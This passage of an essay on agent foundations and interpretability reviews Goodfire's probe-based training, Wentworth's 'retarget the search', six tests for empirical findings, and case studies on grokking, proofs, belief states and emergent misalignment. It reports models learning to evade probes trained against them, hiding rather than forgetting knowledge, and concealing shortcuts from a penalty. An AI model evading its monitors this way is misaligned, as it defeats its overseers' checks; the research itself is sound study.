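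Anthropic has put more effort into two of the four abilities, detecting misbehaviour and finding the causes of particular incidents. It hasn't given up the others, since Lindsey also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. An agent-foundations researcher could fairly say that this change leaves the hardest part of the problem for later. Full explanation may still be possible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together, and that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models.

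### Steering what a network learns

Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, wants to use interpretability during training. Developers ordinarily train a model, test it, change something and start again. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* compares this to steering a bus by looking in a fogged-up mirror. Goodfire wants developers to see what a model would learn from each example and decide which of those things it should learn.

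Goodfire's example is a set of texts that solve arithmetic problems in the style of a pirate. A model trained on them gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire splits each proposed change to the model into components and uses interpretability tools to label them. Some components relate to arithmetic and others to pirate speech. A developer could then keep the arithmetic components and reject the rest.

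Deleting the pirate components doesn't work, because training still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns another way to produce it. Training a model against a probe, a small detector that reads its internal activity, fails for the same reason, as the model learns to evade the probe. Goodfire therefore agrees with Yudkowsky about the simplest version of the idea, but reports that modest changes to the method have kept working so far.

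In one of these, Goodfire tried to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. It attached the probe to a frozen copy of the model and used the probe's output for each answer as a reward. The model in training couldn't change the frozen copy, so it could increase its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own internal activity. Hallucinations fell, and the probe still worked on the trained model after billions of tokens (word fragments) of training.

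This is better evidence than the Google accident about what a carefully designed method can do, and it counts against any claim that training with a detector always ruins the detector. But the model could still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy doesn't recognize. Building the probe also requires knowing which answers are false, which is much easier for facts about the world than for the plans of a system smarter than its makers.

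Another worry is that developers who train with interpretability tools can no longer use those tools as an independent check. Goodfire suggests training with one set and testing with another. That helps to the extent that the two sets have different weaknesses, as with Nanda's layers. Developers also need a way to tell whether they have removed a trait or only suppressed it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared to hide it instead.

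Goodfire's aim comes closest to what agent-foundations researchers mean by design, because success would let people choose what a system learns in training. So far its methods can shape fairly simple behaviours. The company lists several unsolved problems. One is that a model's components may change meaning during training, which would make their labels out of date.

### Retargeting the search

The most complete way to turn inspection into design would be to work out how a network produces its abilities and then build a new system from the parts that people understand. That would require essentially the full explanation that the large interpretability teams no longer treat as their main goal. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search* (2022) proposes a plan that requires less understanding, in which researchers leave most of the network unchanged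 and change only the goal it optimizes for.

Wentworth hopes that a capable AI will contain a general search process that can work towards many different targets. A car's navigation system is similar in that it uses the same map and the same search to find a route to whatever address the driver enters. Researchers would find the AI's search process and learn how it represents its target. They would then find the AI's own concept of something they want it to pursue, and make that concept the target.

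In this plan, the people who inspect the network don't have to define human values or write an intelligent program, because training has already produced the intelligence and the concepts. They only have to connect the right two parts of the network. The plan would also give the theory of natural latents a practical use, because the theory is supposed to provide a way to tell which of the AI's concepts people can reliably identify.

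The plan assumes that the system has a target to replace. Someone who has driven the same way to work for years may turn left at the bakery and right at the lights without looking up a route. Those habits don't contain a destination that someone could change to redirect the driver. If Soares is right that early powerful systems will be a tangle of competing parts, they may be more like this driver than like a navigation system. Wentworth can answer that a system able to handle many new tasks needs some general way of searching for plans. That is plausible, but the search could be spread across the network or take a different form for each kind of task.

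The AI must also have a concept that is safe to optimize, and a concept that helps it predict people may not be. For example, researchers might look for "what the user wants" and instead find "what the user would approve of", which gives the same answer in most ordinary conversations. A powerful search would then find ways to win approval for things the user doesn't want. Wentworth uses this argument to explain why definitions must be robust and why he puts the theory before the rewiring.

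Finally, researchers have to make the change at the right time. If they act too early, the network may not yet have a suitable concept or a general search. If they act too late, the system may be capable enough to resist, which brings back the shutdown problem. Any further training could also change the target again.

Researchers can at least try the method on small systems. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. They identified eleven channels, or groups of internal values, that tracked where the cheese was. They could sometimes send the network towards other places by changing these values. The network also tended to head for the top right corner, where the cheese had usually been during training, and it still did so when they moved the target.

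## Tests for judging an empirical finding

Agent-foundations researchers don't seem to have published a checklist for judging whether a new empirical result, such as one about how language models represent lies, advances the understanding they want. In *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky complains that AI safety has no "recognition function" for real progress, and that a billion dollars of new funding would therefore produce mostly noise. He doesn't supply such a function.

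Scott Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* (2018) comes closest to providing tests for empirical findings, but its tests are for AI designs, and most findings aren't designs. Garrabrant wants a design to keep working, or at least fail gracefully, if the system becomes more capable, if it is less capable than its makers expected, or if one of its parts outgrows another.

The six questions below are reconstructed from the writings of Garrabrant, Yudkowsky, Wentworth, Altair and others. None of these researchers has endorsed the list.

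1. Do the finding's terms apply to more than one architecture?
2. Is there an argument why it should hold as capability grows?
3. Would it still hold if something optimized against it?
4. Can a designer use it before the system exists?
5. Is it precise enough that someone could show it to be wrong?
6. Do the people who report it state their assumptions, so that others can see when they break?

### More than one architecture

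Physicists building on Sadi Carnot's work on steam engines found that no heat engine can turn more than a fraction $1-T_c/T_h$ of its heat into work, where $T_h$ and $T_c$ are the temperatures of its hot and cold sides. An engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can convert at most half. The rule passes the first test because it depends only on temperatures, so it applies to engines Carnot never saw. The finding that eleven channels in a maze-solving network tracked the cheese fails this test, because another network may have no such channels.

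This test comes from Altair's description of agency as "substrate-independent" and Wentworth's expectation that a good definition will recur in different places. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026) makes the test a matter of degree by considering how different a universe could be before an alignment strategy stopped working there. For example, what a Turing machine can compute would be the same in any universe. The rule of thumb that a problem is practical only if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size depends on some general facts about our universe. What a particular chip does depends on its own physics.

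A finding can appear to pass this test if researchers describe it in general terms. For example, they may see a pattern in five language models and report that "agents" behave this way. If the models share an architecture and most of their training text, the five observations provide little more evidence than one. In *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell suggest a better check, which is to train networks with different architectures on different data and see whether they converge.

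### Growing capability

Garrabrant imagines a system in which one part suggests plans and another looks for faults in them. Suppose the checker wrongly passes one bad plan in a thousand, and the suggester keeps producing bad plans until one gets through. The chance that it succeeds within $n$ tries is

$$1-0.999^n,$$

which is 1% for ten tries, 63% for a thousand and almost 100% for ten thousand. "The checker catches 99.9% of bad plans" may be an accurate finding about today's suggester, but it gives no reason to trust the checker against a much stronger one.

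Suppose the suggester writes mathematical proofs and a program checks every step. If the program is correct and the axioms are true, the program will accept no false theorem, because a false theorem has no valid proof. This setup passes the second test, since even a cleverer suggester could not get a false theorem accepted. Garrabrant checks a design in a similar way, by considering what would happen if the system really did maximize whatever it is optimizing for.

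An argument can mention growing capability and still support the wrong conclusion. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) recalls people saying in 1998 that an AI smart enough to kill everyone would also be smart enough to see that doing so wasn't good. At most, this argument shows what the AI would know, but the worry is about what it would want. A graph showing steady improvement over four generations of models also only appears to pass the test, unless someone can explain what drives the trend.

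### Optimization against the finding

A 16-bit checksum is a number that a computer calculates from a file to detect later damage. It misses about one random error in 65,536. A thief can change a payment order undetected in a fraction of a second by altering unimportant characters until the checksum matches the original. The finding about random errors is correct, but it fails the third test because it doesn't apply to deliberate changes.

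A bank can do better with two secret random numbers, $a$ and $b$. It treats the order as a number $m$, chooses a large prime $p$ that exceeds every possible order, and attaches the tag

$$t=am+b \pmod p.$$

A thief who sees one order and its tag still can't tell which value of $a$ the bank chose, because every value fits with some $b$. A forged tag $t'$ on a different order $m'$ works only if

$$a=\frac{t'-t}{m'-m}\pmod p,$$

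which is true for exactly one of the $p$ equally likely values. With $p=2^{61}-1$, a single forgery succeeds about once in two billion billion attempts, and a superintelligent thief would have the same odds.

This test is based on *Why Agent Foundations?*, where Wentworth explains why zero mutual information holds up against an adversary but zero correlation does not. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that training can't reliably give a system the intended goal, however well developers specify it. Findings about trained systems therefore especially need this test.

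Developers often hire people to attack a safeguard, then report that nobody broke it. This is useful, but it shows only that the safeguard withstood those attackers for the time they had.

### Use before the system exists

In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by stacking graphite and uranium in layers. If each neutron leads on average to $k$ neutrons in the next generation, one starting neutron produces a total of

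$$1+k+k^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k}.$$

The total is 10 when $k=0.9$ and 100 when $k=0.99$. Its reciprocal, $1-k$, falls to zero as the pile approaches a self-sustaining reaction. The team plotted a quantity of this kind as they added layers, so they could predict how large the pile would have to be while it was still too small to sustain a reaction. The reaction started at about the fifty-seventh layer, as they expected.

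Altair cites nuclear physicists as people who got their first attempts mostly right. They crossed a threshold beyond the range of their measurements, as alignment researchers would have to. But Fermi's team had a formula that connected the small pile to the large one, and could stop adding layers at any time.

One test of an empirical finding is whether it helps developers build better systems. The test comes mainly from Yudkowsky's complaint that detecting a bad plan in one system doesn't show anyone how to build a better one. Wentworth and Lorell add that trial and error tends to work well in engineering only where theory has already narrowed the search. For example, a ranking of ten finished models by how often they lie helps a customer choose one, but it fails the test because it doesn't help a developer train a new model to be honest.

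Some recipes look like design knowledge but don't help developers design a new system. Suppose developers train dozens of models, test each one, and find that adding 10% more examples of honest answers to the training data halves the rate of lying. They may have to repeat the whole search for the next system.

### Precision

Yudkowsky's character Beth complains about rocket designers whose plans are too vague for anyone to prove wrong. The claim "Models are becoming better aligned" is also too vague, since people who disagree about it may agree about every observation.

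Richard Ngo pressed Yudkowsky and his allies for impressive advance predictions, partly because such predictions help distinguish an exact concept from an evocative metaphor. Wentworth offered one about a bacterium that can turn substance A into B and B back into A. If the round trip wastes energy, expected utility theory predicts that the bacterium will shut down one of the pathways. A biologist could measure this, so the prediction passes Ngo's test.

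The finding would stop passing the test if its defenders explained away every exception. Biologists do find cells that run cycles that seem to waste energy, and sometimes explain them as a source of heat or a way to adjust a reaction quickly. These explanations may be right. But defenders who can always add another goal to explain a bacterium's behaviour are only making the empty claim that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. To avoid this, they have to say in advance which observations would count against the finding.

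### Assumptions

The bank's guarantee depends on using each pair of secret numbers only once. If it sends two orders with the same pair, a thief can subtract one tag from the other:

$$t_1-t_2=a(m_1-m_2)\pmod p.$$

The thief knows everything here except $a$, so the thief can solve for $a$, find $b$, and forge any order. The bank passes the sixth test because it can state this assumption and check its own records for a repeated pair.

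Garrabrant accepts that people may have to build an AI that isn't robust to scale, but he wants them to realize they are doing so. One of his examples is a system that chooses actions by predicting what people would approve of, with many predictions stacked on one another. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and any error spoils the result, a stack of a hundred works only 37% of the time. A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* is less worried about this kind of failure because engineers can measure whether a component performs well above the level it needs.

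A list of assumptions isn't much use if nobody checks them. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected a yield of about 6 megatons. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the bomb's lithium, would take no part in the reaction. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons. In AI research, "provided the model is not deceiving us" is often this kind of assumption, because it is easy to state but there is no reliable way to check it.

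### How to score a finding

A reader should start with precision and assumptions, because without them there is no definite claim to judge. Adding up the passes would be misleading. The checksum passes four of the six tests and still lets the thief through. There are three possible verdicts:

- The finding meets the standard if it passes all six tests and concerns something that decides whether a system pursues what its makers intend.
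- It supplies a part if it passes some of the tests and people can say which further result would complete it.
- Otherwise it bears on something else, which may still be important. Carnot's limit belongs here, since it has nothing to do with an AI's goals, and so does a finding that makes only today's chatbots safer.

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in one model that identifies 95% of its lies on 2,000 test questions. This claim is precise, but it concerns only one model and nobody knows why it holds, so it isn't part of a principled understanding of alignment. Suppose they then find the same pattern in several kinds of networks and can explain why any system that keeps track of the truth must have it. The finding would then be part of a principled understanding. To meet the full standard, they would also have to show that the pattern still identifies lies when a system is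 optimized to evade it, and that developers can use it to produce an honest system.

Two careful readers may still disagree about a verdict, most often about whether the argument from growing capability is good, but they will know what they disagree about.

### Whether experiments can count

Altair finds it hard to think of an experiment that would help with his work, and compares the suggestion that he run one to being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and today's models don't display what he wants to understand. He thinks people already have the facts they need, so he wants to work out what follows from them, such as what fraction of AI systems will come to seek resources and power as a means to other goals. Chemists, by contrast, needed experiments because everyday experience doesn't contain enough information to determine what matter is made of.

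The anonymous critic of Altair's post replies that researchers can already experiment on people and current AI models, and that someone who can't think of a relevant experiment has no way to find out that the theory is wrong. Nate Showell, another commenter on the post, compares agent foundations to string theory, which experiments can't test because of its subject matter.

Altair answered that he constantly worries whether his assumptions match reality, and that he had meant only experiments like training a network. After more than three years he has nothing ready to test, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more years. This is a fair defence of early-stage research, but it also means outsiders can't yet tell whether the work is succeeding.

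Wentworth and Lorell look for feedback sooner. They check their mathematics against ordinary physical systems such as a gas, and hope to learn which concepts are natural by looking inside trained networks. One commenter on *The Plan* thinks that they still move too quickly from a few examples to a general theory, and that they treat a particular tree and the category of trees as the same kind of concept.

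MIRI made the largest attempt to combine theory with experiment when its staff built software to test their intuitions. Soares announced in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had failed, but he didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. The software evidently helped them decide to stop, but it was too imprecise a test to show whether the theory was wrong.

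Some people reject any compromise between theory and experiment. They argue that a general theory of agency, if one is possible, needs no experiments, just as building computers adds nothing to the theory of computation. If no such theory is possible, they say, researchers should run their experiments on something else. They are right about theorems, since experiments can't make a theorem truer, but researchers also need to examine real systems to find out whether a theorem's assumptions describe them. Experiments on weak systems can't by themselves answer the question about growing capability. Fermi's team could answer their question because they had both measurements and a formula.

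### The charge that nothing could pass

If no present finding can meet the standard, then none seems able to count against the people who set it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They expected Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be full of evidence for its title, and complain that it isn't. The three run an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make them wrong.

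Part of the charge is correct as a matter of probability. Suppose someone is 80% sure that alignment is very hard, and thinks that today's models would misbehave seriously with a probability of 90% if it is and 60% if it isn't. If the models do misbehave, this person should become

$$\frac{0.8\times0.9}{0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.6}\approx 86\%$$

sure. If they don't, the same calculation gives 50%. This bears out Carlsmith's complaint about people who count only the bad behaviour. A person can consistently say that current models provide no evidence either way, but then has to stop citing their failures.

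Defenders can reply that the standard describes what people would need to know before relying on a system far more capable than themselves, and that a finding that falls short of it is not evidence that disaster is likely. An engineer who refuses to approve a bridge without knowing the strength of its steel isn't predicting that it will fall. This reply defends the standard, but Yudkowsky also makes the much stronger claim that people who go ahead without such understanding will almost certainly die, which needs separate evidence.

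Nobody can safely test the whole of Yudkowsky's claim, because that would require building the system. But researchers can test several of its premises, including whether abilities jump suddenly, whether new kinds of misbehaviour keep appearing as models improve, and whether good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. If the results kept contradicting these premises, he would have to become less confident, even though none of the results met the six tests.

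Even Yudkowsky doesn't ask for certainty, so the standard is also less demanding than it may seem. A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* wants plans with achievable tolerances, just as engineers allow for a realistic rate of hardware failure. The bank's tag shows that people can sometimes guarantee a property against an adversary of any intelligence, though that property is much simpler than good intentions. No one knows whether they can do the same for an AI's goals.

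Agent foundations may be open to refutation. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, an unfinished sketch, complains that people who fail at agent foundations give up without showing that it is impossible. It proposes listing every level of generality at which someone could define agency, from pure mathematics down to particular machines. If someone could show that no definition at any of these levels has enough content to prove anything useful about alignment, researchers would know to stop. If the argument failed at some level, they would know to look there next.

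## The tests applied to four findings

Experiments on trained neural networks have produced some results that come close to what agent-foundations researchers ask for. In one case, researchers explained almost completely how a small network does arithmetic. In another, a theory predicted a pattern inside networks before anyone had looked for it. Researchers have also found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, and that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways. The researchers had other aims, so saying that a finding fails a test is not a criticism of their work.

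### A network that adds on a clock

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 7 + 8 makes 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training and kept the rest for testing. The network soon memorized the training sums but did badly on the test sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the test sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

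Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to do the sums by trigonometry. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and scores every possible answer by how well its angle matches the total. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. The 7 becomes 210 degrees and the 8 becomes 240, which makes 450, the same direction as 90 degrees or three o'clock. An answer $c$ gets the score

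$$\cos\big(30^\circ\times(7+8-c)\big),$$

which is 1 for the right answer. The neighbouring answers, 2 and 4, score 0.87, so the right answer wins by only 0.13. The lead grows if the network does the same calculation again with 150 degrees to the hour and adds the two scores:

| Answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
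| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The trained network used five such step sizes, which Nanda and colleagues call key frequencies. With only one, the right answer on the 113-hour clock would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. With all five weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

Deleting any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its answers much worse. Deleting everything except the five cut its error by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. The explanation also accounted for the delay before the network could do new sums. The trigonometric mechanism formed gradually between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while scores on new sums hardly moved. The jump came when weight decay, a pressure towards smaller numbers in the network, removed what the network had memorized. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when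 the jump would come, and they called their analysis, which took a lot of manual work, a proof of concept.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation of this kind can convince people and still be incomplete. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) grade an explanation by writing a program that uses it to prove a lower limit on the network's accuracy. If the explanation is good, the program can skip most of the checking and still prove a limit close to the true accuracy.

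The test used 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network attends more to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to most. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, so a 40 gets about twelve times as much as a 38. The networks are right 99.92% of the time on average.

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
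|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing: it tries all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| The whole explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The whole explanation, further simplified | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The proof that uses the separate paths takes about four million times less arithmetic than trying every input, and it loses less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lose much more because of small errors that nobody can explain. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 effects, each of size 0.01 and as likely to be positive as negative. They mostly cancel, so their total is usually around 1, but a proof that doesn't show why they cancel has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation. If so, the problem will get worse in bigger networks, which have more layers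 for errors to pass through.

Later proofs have had the same trouble. Nanda and colleagues had described the input and output of their network's middle layer, but not how the layer computes one from the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this for a closely related network in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Each neuron in the layer acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. The estimate's actual error is 3% to 5%, but the best upper bound they could prove without trying every input was 48% to 70%.

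In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two reshufflings of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of such networks, and Wu and colleagues could not use either to prove a useful minimum accuracy. Using their own explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, three times faster than trying every input. The attempt at a proof exposed a gap in the earlier explanations that human judgement had missed.

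Nobody can yet do this for a whole language model. Interpretability researchers usually describe a simplified stand-in for part of the model, whose "features" have readable labels. In Ladner and Althoff (2026), *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sentence about culturing a pathogen activates features labelled accordingly. When a synonym is swapped in, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and a safety auditor who relied on them would let the request through. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the stand-in can depart from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and cut one of these limits by about 90% by retraining the stand-in. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would survive such rewording. Some of this instability comes from the model itself, since minor rewording changed its prediction of the next word 21%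 of the time.

Another approach gives up worst-case guarantees and aims for a good estimate. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a 2026 paper from the Alignment Research Center, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, including Paul Christiano, estimate a network's average output from its weights without running it on any inputs. In networks with four hidden layers, the method was sometimes more than 100 times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, and its advantage was greater for rarer events. This could help the tester who would otherwise have to examine about as many options as a system will later search. But these networks were untrained, with random weights, and a trained network's dangerous errors may come from what it has learned.

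### The verdict on the arithmetic network

The algorithm does hold in more than one architecture. Other researchers had found networks that average two points on the circle instead of adding the angles, which seemed to show that each network finds its own method. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one algorithm, and they found it in transformers and simpler networks of one to four layers. They also proved how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough. On a clock with $n$ hours, the right answer leads every other by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score, with probability at least $\rho$, if the number of frequencies $m$ satisfies

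$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

Six frequencies are enough to give a lead of one tenth with 90% probability on the 113-hour clock, and ten are enough on a clock with 12,769 hours. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew at about this logarithmic rate. The finding is precise, its assumptions are explicit, and it predicts a property of a network before anyone trains it. It isn't needed for design, though, because people already know how to design machines that add.

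It fails the test of growing capability, because a bigger clock is not a more intelligent system and the proofs get looser as networks get more complicated. It also fails the test of optimization, because a proved accuracy of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs unaccounted for, and an adversary needs only one input that the network gets wrong.

The explanation of clock arithmetic has nothing to do with a system's goals, so by itself it isn't about alignment. The method of turning explanations into proofs does supply part of a principled understanding, because it shows how much an explanation leaves out. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes this kind of interpretability as still largely qualitative and reliant mostly on human judgement, and proved limits are one remedy. The study would come closer to the standard if it included a proof that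 the network never makes certain kinds of mistakes on any input, even if the proof covered only a few kinds.

### Beliefs in the shape of a fractal

A source emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1, and repeats this cycle endlessly. A listener who starts at an unknown point and hears 0 and then 1 knows where the source is in its cycle, because a random 0 would have been followed by another 0. A listener who hears 1 and then 0 can't tell whether the random digit was the first or the second. For both listeners, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the first listener knows that a 0 and then a 1 will follow it. An ideal predictor therefore has to distinguish the two situations, even though the difference doesn't affect its next guess.

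The listener's probabilities for the source's hidden positions make up its belief state. If $\eta$ is the list of these probabilities and the source then produces the symbol $x$, the new list is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}.$$

The table $T^{(x)}$ gives the chance that the source produces $x$ while moving from each position to each other one, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With three hidden positions, every belief state is a point in a triangle. For some sources, the points produced by repeated updating form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

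Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, reasoned that a network trained only to predict the next symbol should hold these belief states inside it. They worked out the fractal for a source with three hidden positions, trained a small transformer on the source's output, and recorded 64 internal values for each input. Then they used linear regression to look for a flat slice through these values that matched the triangle, and found the fractal there.

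Regression can find patterns in noise, so the researchers ran two checks. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a spot in the middle of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. In a second experiment, the source produced two random digits and then a third that depended on both. Many of this source's 36 belief states lead to the same guess about the next digit. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between belief states very well ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is perfect) but matched differences in the next guess poorly ($R^2=0.31$).

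These sources had at most five hidden positions, and Shai and colleagues had not shown that the network uses the belief states. Later work has addressed much of this. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how a transformer's attention can carry out a restricted version of the updating. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), the model also tracked a variable hidden in text that reads like ordinary language.

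The strongest evidence comes from Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six ordinary language models long strings of letters from 40 sources, 30 of them newly invented, without further training. Regression recovered the belief states from the models' activity with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Overwriting the relevant part of a model's activity with the correct belief state left its predictions about as good as before, while using an unrelated belief state made them much worse. However, the researchers chose sources that the models could already predict well. The models' predictions were also only about as good as those of a program that remembers the last four or so letters, so the models didn't make full use of the belief states they represented.

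### The verdict on belief states

The finding is precise and comes with a detailed list of assumptions. It holds across several model families, and Shai and colleagues mention a separate result for an older type of network. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points out that researchers in computational mechanics and reinforcement learning independently arrived at essentially the same object, which is the kind of recurrence Wentworth expects of a robust definition.

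There is also an argument that better predictors should hold more accurate belief states, because a system that fails to distinguish two pasts with different futures will eventually predict worse than it could have. Like the world-model theorem, this is an asymptotic claim with a reason behind it. But the argument shows only that the information must be present. For a source as complicated as human language, the belief states would need more dimensions than the network has, and nobody knows what it would drop. This is hard to check because, as *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, there is no ground truth for the hidden states behind ordinary text.

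The finding is weakest under optimization. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts one of their sources perfectly without representing belief states in a form that linear regression can find. A network optimized to hide its belief states could therefore do so without predicting less accurately. On design, people can work out the pattern before training, but only when they already know how the source works.

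This finding supplies part of a principled understanding of alignment. It concerns beliefs, and a system's goals would need a separate theory. Of the four findings, this one comes closest to how researchers in this tradition want to work, because the theory came first and the experiment could have refuted it. A useful next experiment would penalize a network whenever regression can recover its belief states. Because the experimenters know the true belief states, they could check whether a better method still finds them.

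### Harmful answers from narrow training

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model to write insecure code made it give harmful answers on unrelated topics, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrow task, and they had little reason to expect an effect outside that task.

Other researchers have since produced the same effect with different kinds of training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its own subject eight times, for 1,344 answers:

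| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medical | 360 | 26.8% |
| Financial | 464 | 34.5% |
| Sports | 367 | 27.3% |

The three models also seem to have changed in similar ways. The experimenters took pairs of good and bad answers, all written by the medical model, and measured whether fine-tuning had made the bad answer more likely relative to the good one. It had for nine of the ten pairs held back for checking, in the financial and sports models as well as the medical one.

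According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears in many model families and sizes. It appears even when fine-tuning can change a layer's output in only one direction, which is about the smallest change possible. But the measured rate depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 100, and researchers count those below 30 as misaligned. If 20% of answers score below 30 and another 10% score between 30 and 40, moving the cutoff to 40 raises the rate from 20% to 30%. A single rate also doesn't distinguish a model that has become malicious from one that has become worse at answering questions.

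Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so far. One idea is that a model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and bad examples make it more likely to speak as a careless or malicious one. Another is that "behave badly" is easier to learn than "behave badly only when writing code".

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers evidence on both. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, so some of the effect depends on what the model had already learned. The experimenters also varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better behaved elsewhere, and found no strong example. This fits the idea that the broad change is easier to learn, though they may have missed a narrow solution. *Not All Misalignment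 Is Alike* says no one can compare the rival explanations because researchers have tested them in different set-ups.

The finding could be good news. If bad code and bad medical advice are connected inside a model, good behaviours may be connected too, and training on a few of them could improve the rest. But people can learn to write insecure code for a security course without becoming malicious. A more capable model might do the same, and then neither good nor bad behaviour would spread beyond what it was trained on.

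### The verdict on emergent misalignment

This finding does worst of the four on the tests, but it is the only one that directly concerns whether a system does what its makers intend. It also bears on how training affects the goal a system ends up with, a question that coherence theorems and natural latents leave open.

The effect is robust across language models, but these share an architecture and much of their training text. The claim that the effect exists is precise, but its size is not, and not every study states how its judge and threshold affect the result. There is no accepted reason to expect the effect to grow, shrink or stay the same as models become more capable. Training models until the measured rate fell might only teach them to answer the judge's questions well. The accidental penalty in Google's training run similarly made a model mention shortcuts less often without making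 it take fewer. Developers can use the finding before they fine-tune a model, but mainly as a warning to test the model more widely afterwards.

The finding doesn't yet supply a part of principled understanding, because nobody knows why it holds. It is better seen as an observation that a theory of training would have to explain, as Maxwell's theory explained Faraday's experiments. The researchers could bring it closer to the standard by using each proposed explanation to predict, before any training, which of several new datasets will make a model broadly misaligned.

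### Whether networks converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh and colleagues, proposes that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. On this view, a network that learns from pictures and one that learns from text are both recovering the reality that produced their data. Huh and colleagues expect larger models and more varied data and tasks to drive the convergence.

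The main evidence comes from comparing neighbours. The test uses 1,000 pictures with captions. For each picture, it identifies the ten other pictures that the picture network represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the text network represents most similarly. Two unrelated networks would have an average of 0.1 neighbours in common out of ten. Real networks share more, and the overlap grows as the networks improve.

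Agreement about neighbours is weak. If 100 people stand a metre apart in a straight line and then bend it into a horseshoe, nearly everyone keeps the same neighbours, but the two people at the ends go from 99 metres apart to perhaps a few. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the convergence is mostly of this local kind, and calls its version of the hypothesis Aristotelian.

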